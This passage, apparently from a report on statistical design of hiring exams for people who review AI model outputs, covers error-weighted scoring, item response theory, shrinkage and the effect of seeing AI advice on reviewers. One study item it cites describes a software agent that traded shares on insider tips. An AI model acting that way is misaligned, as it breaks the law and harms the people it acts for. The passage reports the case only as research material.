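An exam of realistic length can therefore tell strong candidates from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank two good candidates who differ by a few points. An employer with only 20 items that the model got wrong should use them to reject very low scorers, not to rank the rest.

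The calculation treats the two candidates' results as independent. If they answer the same items, the comparison is usually more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied how to rate AI systems with a limited number of human judgements. The paper notes that a ranking depends on errors in the differences between systems, and it found that more accurate individual scores did not always lead to a better choice of system. So all candidates should get the same items, or at least sets of equal difficulty.

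### Why an exam of model errors alone fails

Model-wrong items are scarce and useful, but an exam that contains nothing else would reward candidates for always opposing the model. On questions with two options, they would score 100% without understanding any of them. They could do this even if the exam didn't show the model's answers, as long as they could guess them or consult the same model. At work, such reviewers would also overturn every right answer the model gave.

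Adding items the model gets right removes the reward for always opposing it, but if these items are the majority, the exam rewards always copying it. If the model is right on 60% of the items, a candidate who always copies it scores 60%, and one who always opposes it scores 40%. The copier adds nothing at work but outscores many honest candidates. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, either strategy scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin, but you still can't tell from the total whether a candidate is better at catching errors or at leaving right answers alone.

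Separate scores reveal both strategies. The opposer has a q0 of 100% and a q1 of 0%, and the copier has the reverse. For each of them, the two scores add up to 100%, and at that total a reviewer's disagreement with the model is no evidence of whether the model is wrong.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent measure for AI models that judge other models' answers. It is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so a judge that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. Such a judge can still have high ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.5% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, so a judge that accepted all its answers would have been right 80.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did only slightly better when it judged those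 answers, with an accuracy of 84%.

Candidates gain less from automatically rejecting the model's answer when each item has more options. With five options, a candidate who rejects the model's answer and picks at random from the other four gets 25% of the items the model got wrong right, compared with 20% for guessing among all five.

### A controlled mix in practice

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each student answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers did not alter any of the AI's answers. In the first experiment, 100 students worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles. In the second, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. All the students saw the AI's answer to each question,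 except a control group in the first experiment.

They reported separately how often students agreed with the AI when it was right and how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the correct one. These rates are q1 and q0 for people who can see the model's answer.

On the LSAT questions, students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and students who also saw its probability for each option scored 47.0%. These totals are close, but the first group had a q1 of 62.5% and a q0 of 27.5%, while the second had 55.0% and 35.0%. If these rates held in a job where the model was right on 80% of cases, the first group would be 4.5 percentage points more accurate. If the model was right on 20%, the second group would be ahead by the same amount. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, more than three of the four groups averaged.

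This design was meant for comparing groups and would be too small for choosing individuals. Four model-wrong items allow only five possible scores, and for a person with a q0 of 37.5% the standard error is about 24 percentage points. Even with groups of 20 students, the differences in q0 on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), although q0 ranged from 16.2% to 37.5% across the four groups with AI help. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

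They also chose difficult questions on purpose, including puzzles that most participants in an earlier study had got wrong. That makes sense for an experiment on how people use advice, but the results don't estimate q0 on a random sample of the model's errors. An employer who wants such an estimate must sample at random within each kind of case.

### The best split for routed cases

Suppose the aim is to estimate each candidate's accuracy on routed cases, 40% of which the model gets wrong. The estimate is 0.4 × q0 + 0.6 × q1. If typical candidates have a q0 near 45% and a q1 near 90%, its variance with *n*0 model-wrong items and *n*1 model-right items is:

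0.4² × (0.45 × 0.55) ÷ *n*0 + 0.6² × (0.90 × 0.10) ÷ *n*1

Adding an item to one group reduces that group's term by roughly the term divided by the number of items already in the group. If an extra item would help more in one group than in the other, moving an item across improves the exam. At the best split the two reductions are equal, and this happens when the number of items in each group is proportional to its share of the routed cases times the standard deviation of a single answer:

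model-wrong: 0.4 × √(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.199

model-right: 0.6 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.180

share of model-wrong items = 0.199 ÷ (0.199 + 0.180) = about 52%

This rule is called Neyman allocation, and *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Model-wrong cases make up 40% of the work but get 52% of the items because candidates' answers to them are less predictable. If nearly every candidate is right on a group of cases, a few items are enough to confirm that.

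The table shows what different splits of 120 items would achieve with the same typical candidate.

| Split | Model-wrong items | Model-right items | Standard error of accuracy on routed cases | Standard error of q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases (10% model-wrong) | 12 | 108 | 6.0 points | 14.4 points |
| Same as routed cases (40%) | 48 | 72 | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Neyman allocation (52%) | 63 | 57 | 3.5 points | 6.3 points |
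| Mostly model-wrong (80%) | 96 | 24 | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |

Moving from the ordinary mix to the routed mix brings nearly all the improvement, and the exact optimum adds very little. Choi and colleagues found the same in a related problem, estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by checking 200 of its answers. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 points, compared with 2.41 for Neyman allocation, the theoretical optimum. Taking equal numbers from every group gave 4.56 points, because many of the checks went to groups that contained few answers.

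Neyman allocation also requires values of q0 and q1 before the exam exists, so the employer needs a pilot with people similar to the candidates. In a small pilot, everyone might get all ten model-right items correct. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more model-right items. Choi and colleagues prevent this by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to the pilot result, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

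A small pilot may still mislead. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which answers people should rate, and found that unequal allocation could increase error when an automatic judge scored answers confidently but human ratings of them varied. They recommend starting with proportional sampling. An employer with little pilot data can therefore copy the routed mix in the exam, or use half of each kind, and lose almost nothing.

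A more unequal split can be justified when one kind of error is more harmful or one kind of item costs more to prepare. If a missed model error is twice as harmful as a wrongly overturned answer, the employer doubles the 0.199, and the best share of model-wrong items rises to 69%. If it is five times as harmful, the share is 85%. Higher preparation costs for model-wrong items lower their share, because the rule then divides each group's figure by the square root of its cost per item. If a confirmed model-wrong item costs four times as much as a model-right one, the share falls from 52% to 36%. Preparation costs matter most when an exam is for only a few candidates, because with hundreds of candidates, their time costs more than the items.

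Even with the best split, 120 items may not separate A from B. The exam should show a clear difference in their q0, but at work A's higher q1 makes up for most of it. A's accuracy on routed cases is 69% and B's is 73%, a gap of only about 0.8 standard errors on this exam. The employer would need about 680 items to make the gap two standard errors. If a missed error counts twice as much as an overturned right answer, B leads by about 1.8 standard errors on the same 120 items. The employer should therefore calculate the exam's length from the quantity that will decide who is hired, which is often not q0 alone.

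### Which items tell candidates apart

Some items reveal more about candidates than others. Item response theory can measure the difference with its widely used two-parameter version, which gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty. The discrimination describes how sharply the item separates people of different skill. With skill *θ*, difficulty *b* and discrimination *a*, the chance of a right answer is:

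*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

For someone whose skill is half a unit above the difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 62% if the discrimination is 1 and 73% if it is 2. *AUDITA* (2026) fits this curve to groups of people and AI models that answered the same questions about audio recordings, which puts people and models on the same scale.

The amount that an item reveals about a person's skill is called its information:

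information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

An item with a discrimination of 1 has an information of 0.25 if a candidate has a 50% chance of getting it right, but only 0.0475 if the chance is 5% or 95%. Information adds up over independent items (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026), so an employer would need about 316 items with a 5% chance of success to learn as much about a candidate as from 60 items with a 50% chance.

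An item's usefulness also depends on who takes the exam. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of 1.53 and a difficulty of 1.19. By the formula, its information is 0.59 for someone whose skill is also 1.19, but only 0.08 for someone whose skill is −1. The best items for hiring have a difficulty close to the skill level at which the employer would switch from rejecting a candidate to hiring them. Items that separate very weak candidates from weak ones don't help if the employer would reject both.

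An item that every candidate fails doesn't help the employer rank them, because it adds zero to every score. The statistical model can't estimate its difficulty either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that the estimate drifts towards infinity, since a higher difficulty always fits the failures slightly better. An item that every candidate gets right also adds the same amount to every score, and its difficulty estimate drifts towards negative infinity.

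The employer can save time by leaving out most of the items that nobody in the pilot solved, but it should still count them all as failures when estimating q0, because the exam may also have to predict accuracy at work. Suppose 30% of the model-wrong cases went unsolved in the pilot. A candidate who gets 60% of the remaining cases right would have a q0 of about 42% on the full set, not 60%.

The exam should still include a few items that nobody in the pilot solved, because a candidate who can solve them may be the person the employer is looking for. If 5% of people can solve an item, a pilot with 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of them.

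How much an employer can shorten the exam by dropping weak items depends on the collection of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) analysed benchmarks that test whether AI models behave safely. On three of them, a small number of items carried most of the information, but on another it was spread more evenly. The test-takers were AI models, so these findings may not apply to people.

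Two-option items are less informative than the formula suggests, because it assumes that a candidate with very little skill will almost never answer correctly, whereas guessing gives a 50% chance. If the curve has a floor at 50% to account for this, an item always provides less than half the information it would without guessing, and only a third for a candidate who would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly. Candidates can also score below 50% on model-wrong items, since the answer that misled the model may tempt them too.

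### A trap in ordinary item analysis

Exam designers often drop items that are only weakly related to the total score. In a mixed exam, this can remove the items that measure q0. If 90% of the items are model-right, the total score mostly reflects skill on those items. Any model-wrong item that requires a different skill will then have low discrimination and look like a bad item.

The employer should therefore analyse each kind of item separately, comparing candidates' results on each model-wrong item with their scores on the other model-wrong items. If candidates who do well on the others fail an item more often than those who do poorly, the item may measure something else or its answer key may be wrong, so experts should recheck it before anyone drops it.

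Estimating discrimination also takes many test-takers. *RIDE* (2025) fitted an item response model to 35 AI models' answers to mathematics questions, then repeated the analysis with only the 11 models from the Qwen family. The difficulty estimates from the smaller group agreed less well with human ratings, which the paper attributes to the small number of test-takers. An employer with a dozen pilot participants should look only at the share who got each item right and ignore fine differences in discrimination.

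An exam built with item response theory may still be better scored with plain percentages. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two test-takers with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail different items. This may be statistically sensible, but a rejected candidate would find it hard to understand. A percentage correct on a known type of case is also easier to compare with the model's accuracy.

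### Hard for the model, hard for people

We can't tell how difficult people will find an item from a model's failure on it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from the answers of many language models and compared it with human measures of difficulty. The two had little or no positive correlation on most datasets. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the correlations were weakly positive, while on MMLU-Pro most were close to zero or negative. For the mathematics questions in *RIDE*, the rank correlation between difficulty for models and human difficulty ratings was 0.34.

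These findings seem to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, whose committees did much worse on the questions that the model got wrong. But the committees answered the questions, while the mathematics benchmark relied on people's ratings of how hard each question was, and people may rate a question as easy and then get it wrong. Neither kind of result lets an employer infer how hard a particular item is for people from how often the model fails it.

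The employer has to pilot the items the model got wrong before using them in the exam. Items that roughly 30% to 70% of pilot participants answer correctly are the most useful for ranking candidates. If participants answer nearly all the items correctly, the exam can be short and the employer can hire almost anyone who passes. If they get nearly all of them wrong, no exam will help much, and the employer should reconsider whether people can do this work.

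### A version with two skills

A single skill can't describe a pair like A and B, who each lead on one kind of item. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) describes a version of the two-parameter curve for several skills, in which each item has a separate discrimination for each one. With two skills, the chance of a right answer is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a*1*θ*1 + *a*2*θ*2 − *b*)))

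In the simplest case, model-right items depend only on the first skill and model-wrong items only on the second, all with a discrimination of 1. If A has a 95% chance of getting a model-right item correct and B has an 85% chance, A is 1.2 units ahead on the first skill. If A has a 30% chance on a model-wrong item and B has a 55% chance, B is 1.0 unit ahead on the second. An item that depends on both skills equally, with discriminations of 0.5, would separate A from B by less than 0.1 units. It could be excellent for telling people who are good at both skills from people who are bad at both, but it would be almost useless for choosing between A and B.

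The data alone do not determine what the two skills are. The same paper notes that, under the usual assumptions about how skills are distributed, rotating the two skill axes leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The employer has to fix the axes, for example by requiring that model-right items depend only on the first skill. Otherwise the software may report a "second skill" unrelated to catching model errors.

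The job may also not require two separate skills. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, an experiment in which 667 people solved reasoning tasks with and without AI help, found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with AI were distinct traits. But a further result from the same research, reported in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), suggests that ability with AI is fairly general. People who improved most with AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to improve most on questions it couldn't (the correlation was 0.80, though the data are compatible with values from 0.53 to 0.96).

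That is evidence against a sharp division between skill on cases the model gets right and skill on cases it gets wrong. However, it concerns how much people gained from working with an AI, while q0 measures how often a reviewer's final answer is right when the model's is wrong. If an employer's own pilot finds a correlation near 0.8 between q0 and q1, a single overall skill score will rank most candidates well. If the correlation is close to zero, the employer should keep the two scores separate until the last step.

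### From answers to a score

Suppose A and B take the exam with 63 model-wrong and 57 model-right items and perform about as well as their true abilities predict.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-wrong items right | 19 of 63 (30.2%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Model-right items right | 54 of 57 (94.7%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) |
| Raw exam score | 60.8% | 69.2% |
| Reweighted to the routed cases | 68.9% | 72.7% |
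| Reweighted after shrinkage | 69.1% | 73.2% |

The raw score has no meaning outside the exam, because it depends on a mix of items that the employer chose for convenience. To correct this, the employer can weight q0 by 0.4 and q1 by 0.6, the corresponding shares of the routed cases. If the routing rule changes, the employer can use the new shares without giving the exam again, as long as the change doesn't affect q0 and q1.

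The same method works for types of error. If 70% of the model's routed errors are misread questions and 30% are misapplied rules, but the exam contains equal numbers of both, a candidate who catches 80% of the first type and 40% of the second has a plain average of 60%. The reweighted q0 is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. A type with a large weight needs enough items, since luck on four items could otherwise decide the whole score. Reweighting can't correct for biased selection of items within a type. If the employer picked only the most interesting misread questions, the 80% applies only to questions like those.

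The next step is to weight mistakes by their severity. If a missed model error counts as a loss of two units and an overturned right answer as a loss of one, A's results imply a loss of 59 units per 100 routed cases, and B's imply 45. Keeping all the model's answers would lose 80 units. On questions with two options, reversing every routed answer also requires no reviewer, and it would lose 60. B is clearly better than both policies, while A barely improves on reversal.

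If a missed error counts as five units of loss, the total loss is 143 for A and 98 for B, but still only 60 for reversing every answer. Neither candidate is then worth hiring for these cases, because the employer would do better to block every routed plan automatically, if blocking a safe plan really does so little harm. A cost-weighted score can therefore make a reviewer look valuable when a simple rule would do better, so the employer should always calculate the loss under that rule too.

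### Shrinking noisy scores

A very high score usually contains some good luck, and a very low one some bad luck. The best estimate of a candidate's ability therefore lies between their score and the average of all candidates:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Suppose q0 scores on 60 items have an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so the real differences have a standard deviation of √(13.6² − 6.4²) = 12 points. The reliability is 12² ÷ 13.6², or about 0.78.

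A candidate who gets 42 of the 60 items right scores 70%, and the estimate is 45 + 0.78 × 25, or about 64%. If the exam had only 10 model-wrong items and the candidate got seven right, the reliability would be 0.37 and the estimate about 54%. The score is the same, but the shorter exam is much weaker evidence that the candidate is exceptional.

If everyone answers the same number of items, shrinkage doesn't change the order of candidates on q0 alone, but it can change their order on the combined score because q0 and q1 have different reliabilities. On the exam with 63 and 57 items, the reliability is about 0.79 for q0 and 0.61 for q1, if real differences in q1 have a standard deviation of 5 points. If one candidate leads by 10 points on q1 and another leads by 14 points on q0, the first is ahead on the routed cases by 0.4 points before shrinkage (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 14). After shrinkage, the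 second is ahead by 0.7 points, because a larger share of the q1 lead was probably luck.

This calculation treats q0 and q1 as unrelated. If they are positively correlated, a high q1 is also some evidence of a high q0, and a statistical model that estimates both together will use that evidence. The employer should shrink everyone's scores towards the same average, because separate averages for, say, people with and without a doctorate would give two candidates different scores for identical answers.

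### The winner's curse

Luck matters most for the candidates an employer is likely to hire, because choosing the highest scorers also favors those who were lucky. Suppose 100 candidates take an exam with 60 model-wrong items, and the employer hires the five with the highest q0 scores. With the figures above, those five would score about 72% on average, but their true q0 would average about 66%. With only 10 model-wrong items, the top five would score about 85% on average, but their true q0 would average about 60%.

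Even if all 100 candidates had a true q0 of exactly 45%, the top five on a 60-item exam would average about 58% by luck alone. An employer who saw only those five scores might conclude that the exam had found exceptional people. The employer could catch this mistake by checking all 100 scores, which would be spread no more widely than chance predicts.

Shrinkage corrects the bias on average, if the employer has estimated the reliability well. A second round with new items provides a direct check. For example, 100 candidates could each answer 30 items, and the best 20 could then answer another 150. This takes 6,000 answers, the same as giving everyone 60 items, but uses half of them to compare people who have a real chance of being hired.

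The finalists' average score on the new items is unaffected by the luck that got them into the second round. Simply pooling the scores from both rounds brings some of that luck back in. Choi and colleagues warn of a similar bias when a pilot's results determine how many more answers people check, and they handle the two stages separately in their estimate.

### Setting the cut-off

The lowest acceptable score depends on what would happen without the reviewer. In the example, the model is right on 60% of the routed cases, so a reviewer who gets 60% right adds nothing when all mistakes cost the same. Paying the reviewer raises this minimum. If reviewing 100 cases costs as much as ten errors, a reviewer must get at least 70% of them right to be worth the money. After shrinkage, the estimate for B is 73.2%, which is above that level, and the estimate for A is 69.1%, just below it.

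Neither result is certain, because the standard error of these estimates is about 2.9 points after shrinkage. There is roughly an 86% chance that B's true accuracy is above 70%. If hiring a reviewer who is a given amount below 70% is as bad as rejecting one who is the same amount above it, the employer can set the cut-off at 70%. An employer who wants to be 90% sure that each person it hires is worth the cost should require an estimated accuracy of about 73.7%, and would narrowly reject B.

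A higher cut-off makes bad hires less likely but leaves fewer people to do the work. An employer that wants to fill ten places may have to take the ten best candidates even if some are below the cut-off. It can then narrow the routing rule so that these reviewers see only cases on which they are likely to do better than the model. Alternatively, it can leave some places empty and keep the model's answers.

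## Testing candidates with and without the model's advice

A reviewer sees the model's answer for every case they check, and that answer can change what they look for, how long they look and how far they trust their own judgement. A q0 measured without the model's answers therefore doesn't measure whether a candidate would still be right after seeing a plausible wrong answer.

The ranking from an unassisted exam would hold if the model's advice made every candidate abandon the same share of their right answers, but it can reverse if the shares differ. Suppose reviewer B has an unassisted q0 of 55% and abandons a third of those right answers, while another candidate has a q0 of 45% and abandons only a tenth. At work, B's q0 is about 37% and the other candidate's is about 41%.

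### How advice changes accuracy

Shi and colleagues compared people who worked alone with people who had one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the other subtasks to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers. The table shows the accuracy of three-person committees.

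| Committee | Model wrong | Model right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

With the models' help, overall accuracy changed by two points at most, but the committees corrected at least 40% fewer of the models' errors. Single raters also did worse on the questions the models got wrong, by 12.6 points with Sonnet's help and 10.8 with Gemini's when each dataset counts equally. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, committees were right 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

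People often missed a right answer that was on the screen. On a dataset about lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The subtask method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about culture, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

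In one case, a software agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report wasn't deceptive, and three people working alone agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, and all three called the report deceptive, the answer Sonnet favoured. They were less confident than the people who had worked alone.

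These comparisons are observational. The groups took part in separate studies, and the records don't show that people were randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Shi and colleagues scored model answers from separate runs, and these answers sometimes differed from the advice people saw.

Differences in answer format can distort a comparison of assisted and unassisted scores. On the culture questions, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected form. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from the subtask group, whose screen restricted what they could enter. Shi and colleagues found that this fault accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset, and they corrected it. Employers should therefore use the same answer format with and without assistance.

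### Which kinds of help mislead people

Jain and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with ten separate groups of raters. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The groups averaged 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences. The table covers seven of the nine kinds of help and only the 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence.

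| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
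| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The evidence consisted of quotations the model had selected from web pages. It raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% and was the only kind of help that produced a clear overall gain. A quotation can be useful even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Seeing the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict together helped raters most when the model was right. On sentences where the model was wrong, it cut their odds of a right answer by roughly half compared with no help. Raters over-relied on the information even though they had read several warnings that it could be misleading.

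Job candidates have a strong reason to concentrate in an exam, so they may do better alone than they would at work, but they may still follow the model's wrong advice. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for an accuracy of at least 80%. The bonus raised unassisted accuracy on the model's errors from about 61% to 67%, though the evidence for this effect is weak (p = 0.049). It did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the model's reasoning and verdict.

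But explanations don't always mislead people. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model raised q0 on law-school logic questions from 27.5% to 47.5%. On visual puzzles, the group with such explanations had the lowest q0 of the four groups with AI help, though the differences could have been due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no clear difference in how often people correctly overrode wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%).

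The effect of a display evidently depends on the task. It may also depend on the reviewers, since the benefit of showing evidence disappeared when Jain and colleagues tested more practised raters. So an assisted exam should show candidates exactly what reviewers will see at work.

### A two-stage exam

An exam can measure both unassisted and assisted skill on the same items. For each item:

1. The candidate answers alone and states a level of confidence.
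2. The software records the answer and locks it.
3. The candidate sees the model's actual output for that item.
4. The candidate keeps the first answer or gives a new one.

Cohen and colleagues used this procedure to test 27 people on visual puzzles, adding an explanation as a third stage. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. Employers should therefore not treat a candidate's growing confidence as a sign of better judgement.

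Studies commonly ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this order. But 20 of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not apply to specialists.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

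relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

RAIR measures correct switches to good advice, and RSR measures correct refusals of bad advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had a RAIR of about 34% and an RSR of about 80%. The employer should report the two separately because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

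Suppose that B takes a two-stage exam with 60 items the model got wrong and 60 it got right.

| B's first answer, then final answer | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 24 | 50 |
| Right, then wrong | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

B first answered 33 of the 60 model-wrong items correctly and kept 24 of those answers after seeing the advice, so B's RSR is 24/33, or 73%. On the model-right items, B first got nine wrong and then corrected six, so B's RAIR is 6/9, or 67%. With the advice, B's q0 fell from 55% to 43% (26/60) and q1 rose from 85% to 93% (56/60).

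Whether the advice helped B depends on the job. On routed cases, 40% of which the model gets wrong, B's accuracy is 73.0% alone and 73.3% with advice. But if missing a model error counts as five times as bad as overturning a right answer, the advice raises B's loss per 100 cases from 99 units to 117, so B would be a better reviewer without it.

The result is different if B checks every case and the model is right on 85% of them. B would be right 80.5% of the time alone, which is worse than the model, but 85.8% of the time with the model's advice, which is slightly better. An employer who used only an unassisted exam might reject B for a job in which B would slightly improve accuracy.

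RSR is a poor basis for ranking candidates because it leaves out how many right answers they had to begin with. A candidate who starts with ten right answers on the model-wrong items and keeps all ten has an RSR of 100% but a final q0 of only 17%. The full relation is:

final q0 = first q0 × RSR + (1 − first q0) × recovery rate

The recovery rate is the share of items the candidate corrects after seeing the model's output, out of those the candidate and the model both got wrong. RAIR and RSR leave out these items, even though a quotation or a faulty step in the model's output may lead the candidate to the right answer. B's recovery rate is 2/27, or about 7%.

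The employer should rank candidates for assisted work by their final q0 and q1, and use the other measures to find out why two candidates differ. For example, a candidate who starts with 28 right answers on the model-wrong items and keeps 27 would finish one item ahead of B. A one-item lead means little with so few items, but B would have lost the five-item lead from the unassisted exam.

RAIR and RSR are also much less precise than you would expect from the size of the exam. B's RAIR is calculated from nine items and has a standard error of about 16 points. Strong candidates make few mistakes on items the model gets right, so an exam measures RAIR least precisely for the people the employer most wants to hire.

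### What recording a first answer may change

People who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. This result doesn't isolate the effect of recording an answer first, since confident people may also resist advice they see before answering.

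Other research suggests that the procedure does affect behaviour. Jain and colleagues cite work in which asking for a first decision reduced over-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that methods like this, which make people think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A two-stage exam may therefore overestimate q0 and underestimate q1 for a job in which reviewers see the advice immediately.

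The employer can measure this effect by showing the advice from the start on a random half of the items. With 30 items the model gets wrong in each half, the difference in one candidate's q0 would have a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to be useful. The average difference over 50 candidates would have a standard error of about 2 points. If the two-stage procedure raises q0 without lowering q1 much, the employer should consider using it for the work itself.

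### Choosing the format for the job

| Arrangement at work | What candidates should see | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Routing without AI help | The case alone | Unassisted q0 and q1 |
| Routing with evidence from the model | The case and the same evidence | q0 and q1 with the evidence |
| Checking, with the model's answer visible from the start | The case and the full display at once | Assisted q0 and q1 |
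| Checking after recording an answer | The two-stage exam | Final q0 and q1 |
| Combining separate answers | The case alone, with a confidence rating | Unassisted q0 and q1, and the quality of the confidence ratings |

If reviewers will never see the model's answer, an unassisted exam is enough for routing, and rejecting someone because they are easily swayed by advice would be a mistake. If the employer later starts showing reviewers the model's answer, the old scores may no longer predict who does best.

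When a rule combines separate answers, reviewers should not see the model's answer before they give their own. Otherwise they may repeat its errors, which leaves fewer right answers to choose from. Some combination rules also use the reviewer's confidence, so the exam should test whether candidates are more confident when they are right.

The two-stage format is useful for checking jobs even if reviewers will see the model's answer immediately. It separates candidates who can't find the right answer from those who find it but abandon it after seeing the model's. The second group might do well in a routing job, or might improve with training. But the employer should base the final choice on items in the same format as the work.

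### Candidates who use a model in secret

Candidates who take an exam at home may consult a model even when the rules forbid it. Studies of unassisted people have the same problem. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help on the task about unsafe plans, but they found no rule on web searches in the other instructions they checked. They don't know how much people used the internet.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, describe in a mathematical model how AI could make hiring tests uninformative. Candidates divide their effort between creative work, such as judging an unfamiliar problem, and mechanical work, such as writing standard code. Creative effort achieves more for able candidates. Mechanical effort achieves the same for everyone, and better AI makes it more productive. The employer sees only the total:

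expected performance = result of creative effort + result of mechanical effort

The test separates strong candidates from weak ones as long as it rewards creative effort enough, because strong candidates can then reach a high score more easily. Once AI is good enough, all candidates rely on mechanical effort. Weak candidates can then reach a high score as easily as strong ones, so the score no longer distinguishes them.

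An ordinary exam taken at home could fail to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. If a model is right on 90% of the items, candidates whose own accuracy is 60%, 75% and 85% can all score about 90% by copying it. Copying the deployed model scores zero on the items it gets wrong, so candidates can't use it to pass that part of the exam.

Suppose a candidate working alone would answer correctly on 50% of the items the model gets wrong (q0) and 85% of the items it gets right (q1), but secretly copies the model on a random 40% of all items. Copying lowers the candidate's q0 to 30% and raises their q1 to 91%. On ordinary cases, where the model is right 90% of the time, this raises the candidate's score from 81.5% to 84.9%. On an exam with equal numbers of items the model gets right and wrong, it lowers the score from 67.5% to 60.5%.

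Candidates who copy the model's answers only when they are unsure lose less. In the extreme case, they copy only on items they would otherwise get wrong, so their accuracy where the model is wrong (q0) stays the same and their accuracy where it is right (q1) rises to 100%. Copying can't raise a candidate's score on model-wrong items, but it may not lower it either, and a dishonest candidate can still gain on the rest of the exam.

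The protection also depends on which model the candidate uses. On the held-out questions that Shi and colleagues analysed, Gemini was right on about 24% of those that Sonnet got wrong and 85% of those that Sonnet got right. A candidate who copied Gemini would therefore have a lower q0 than the unassisted committees. But a newer or stronger model might be right on most of the questions that the deployed model gets wrong, and a candidate who copied it would look like an excellent reviewer.

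Before the exam, the employer should run several leading models on the items and record each one's score. If any model passes easily, the employer needs to supervise the exam closely and should consider deploying that model. Qiu and colleagues report that technology and law firms have increasingly replaced take-home tests with live, supervised ones. An employer with many applicants could use a take-home exam for the first round and retest only the finalists under supervision, with new items.

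### When shared wrong answers reveal copying

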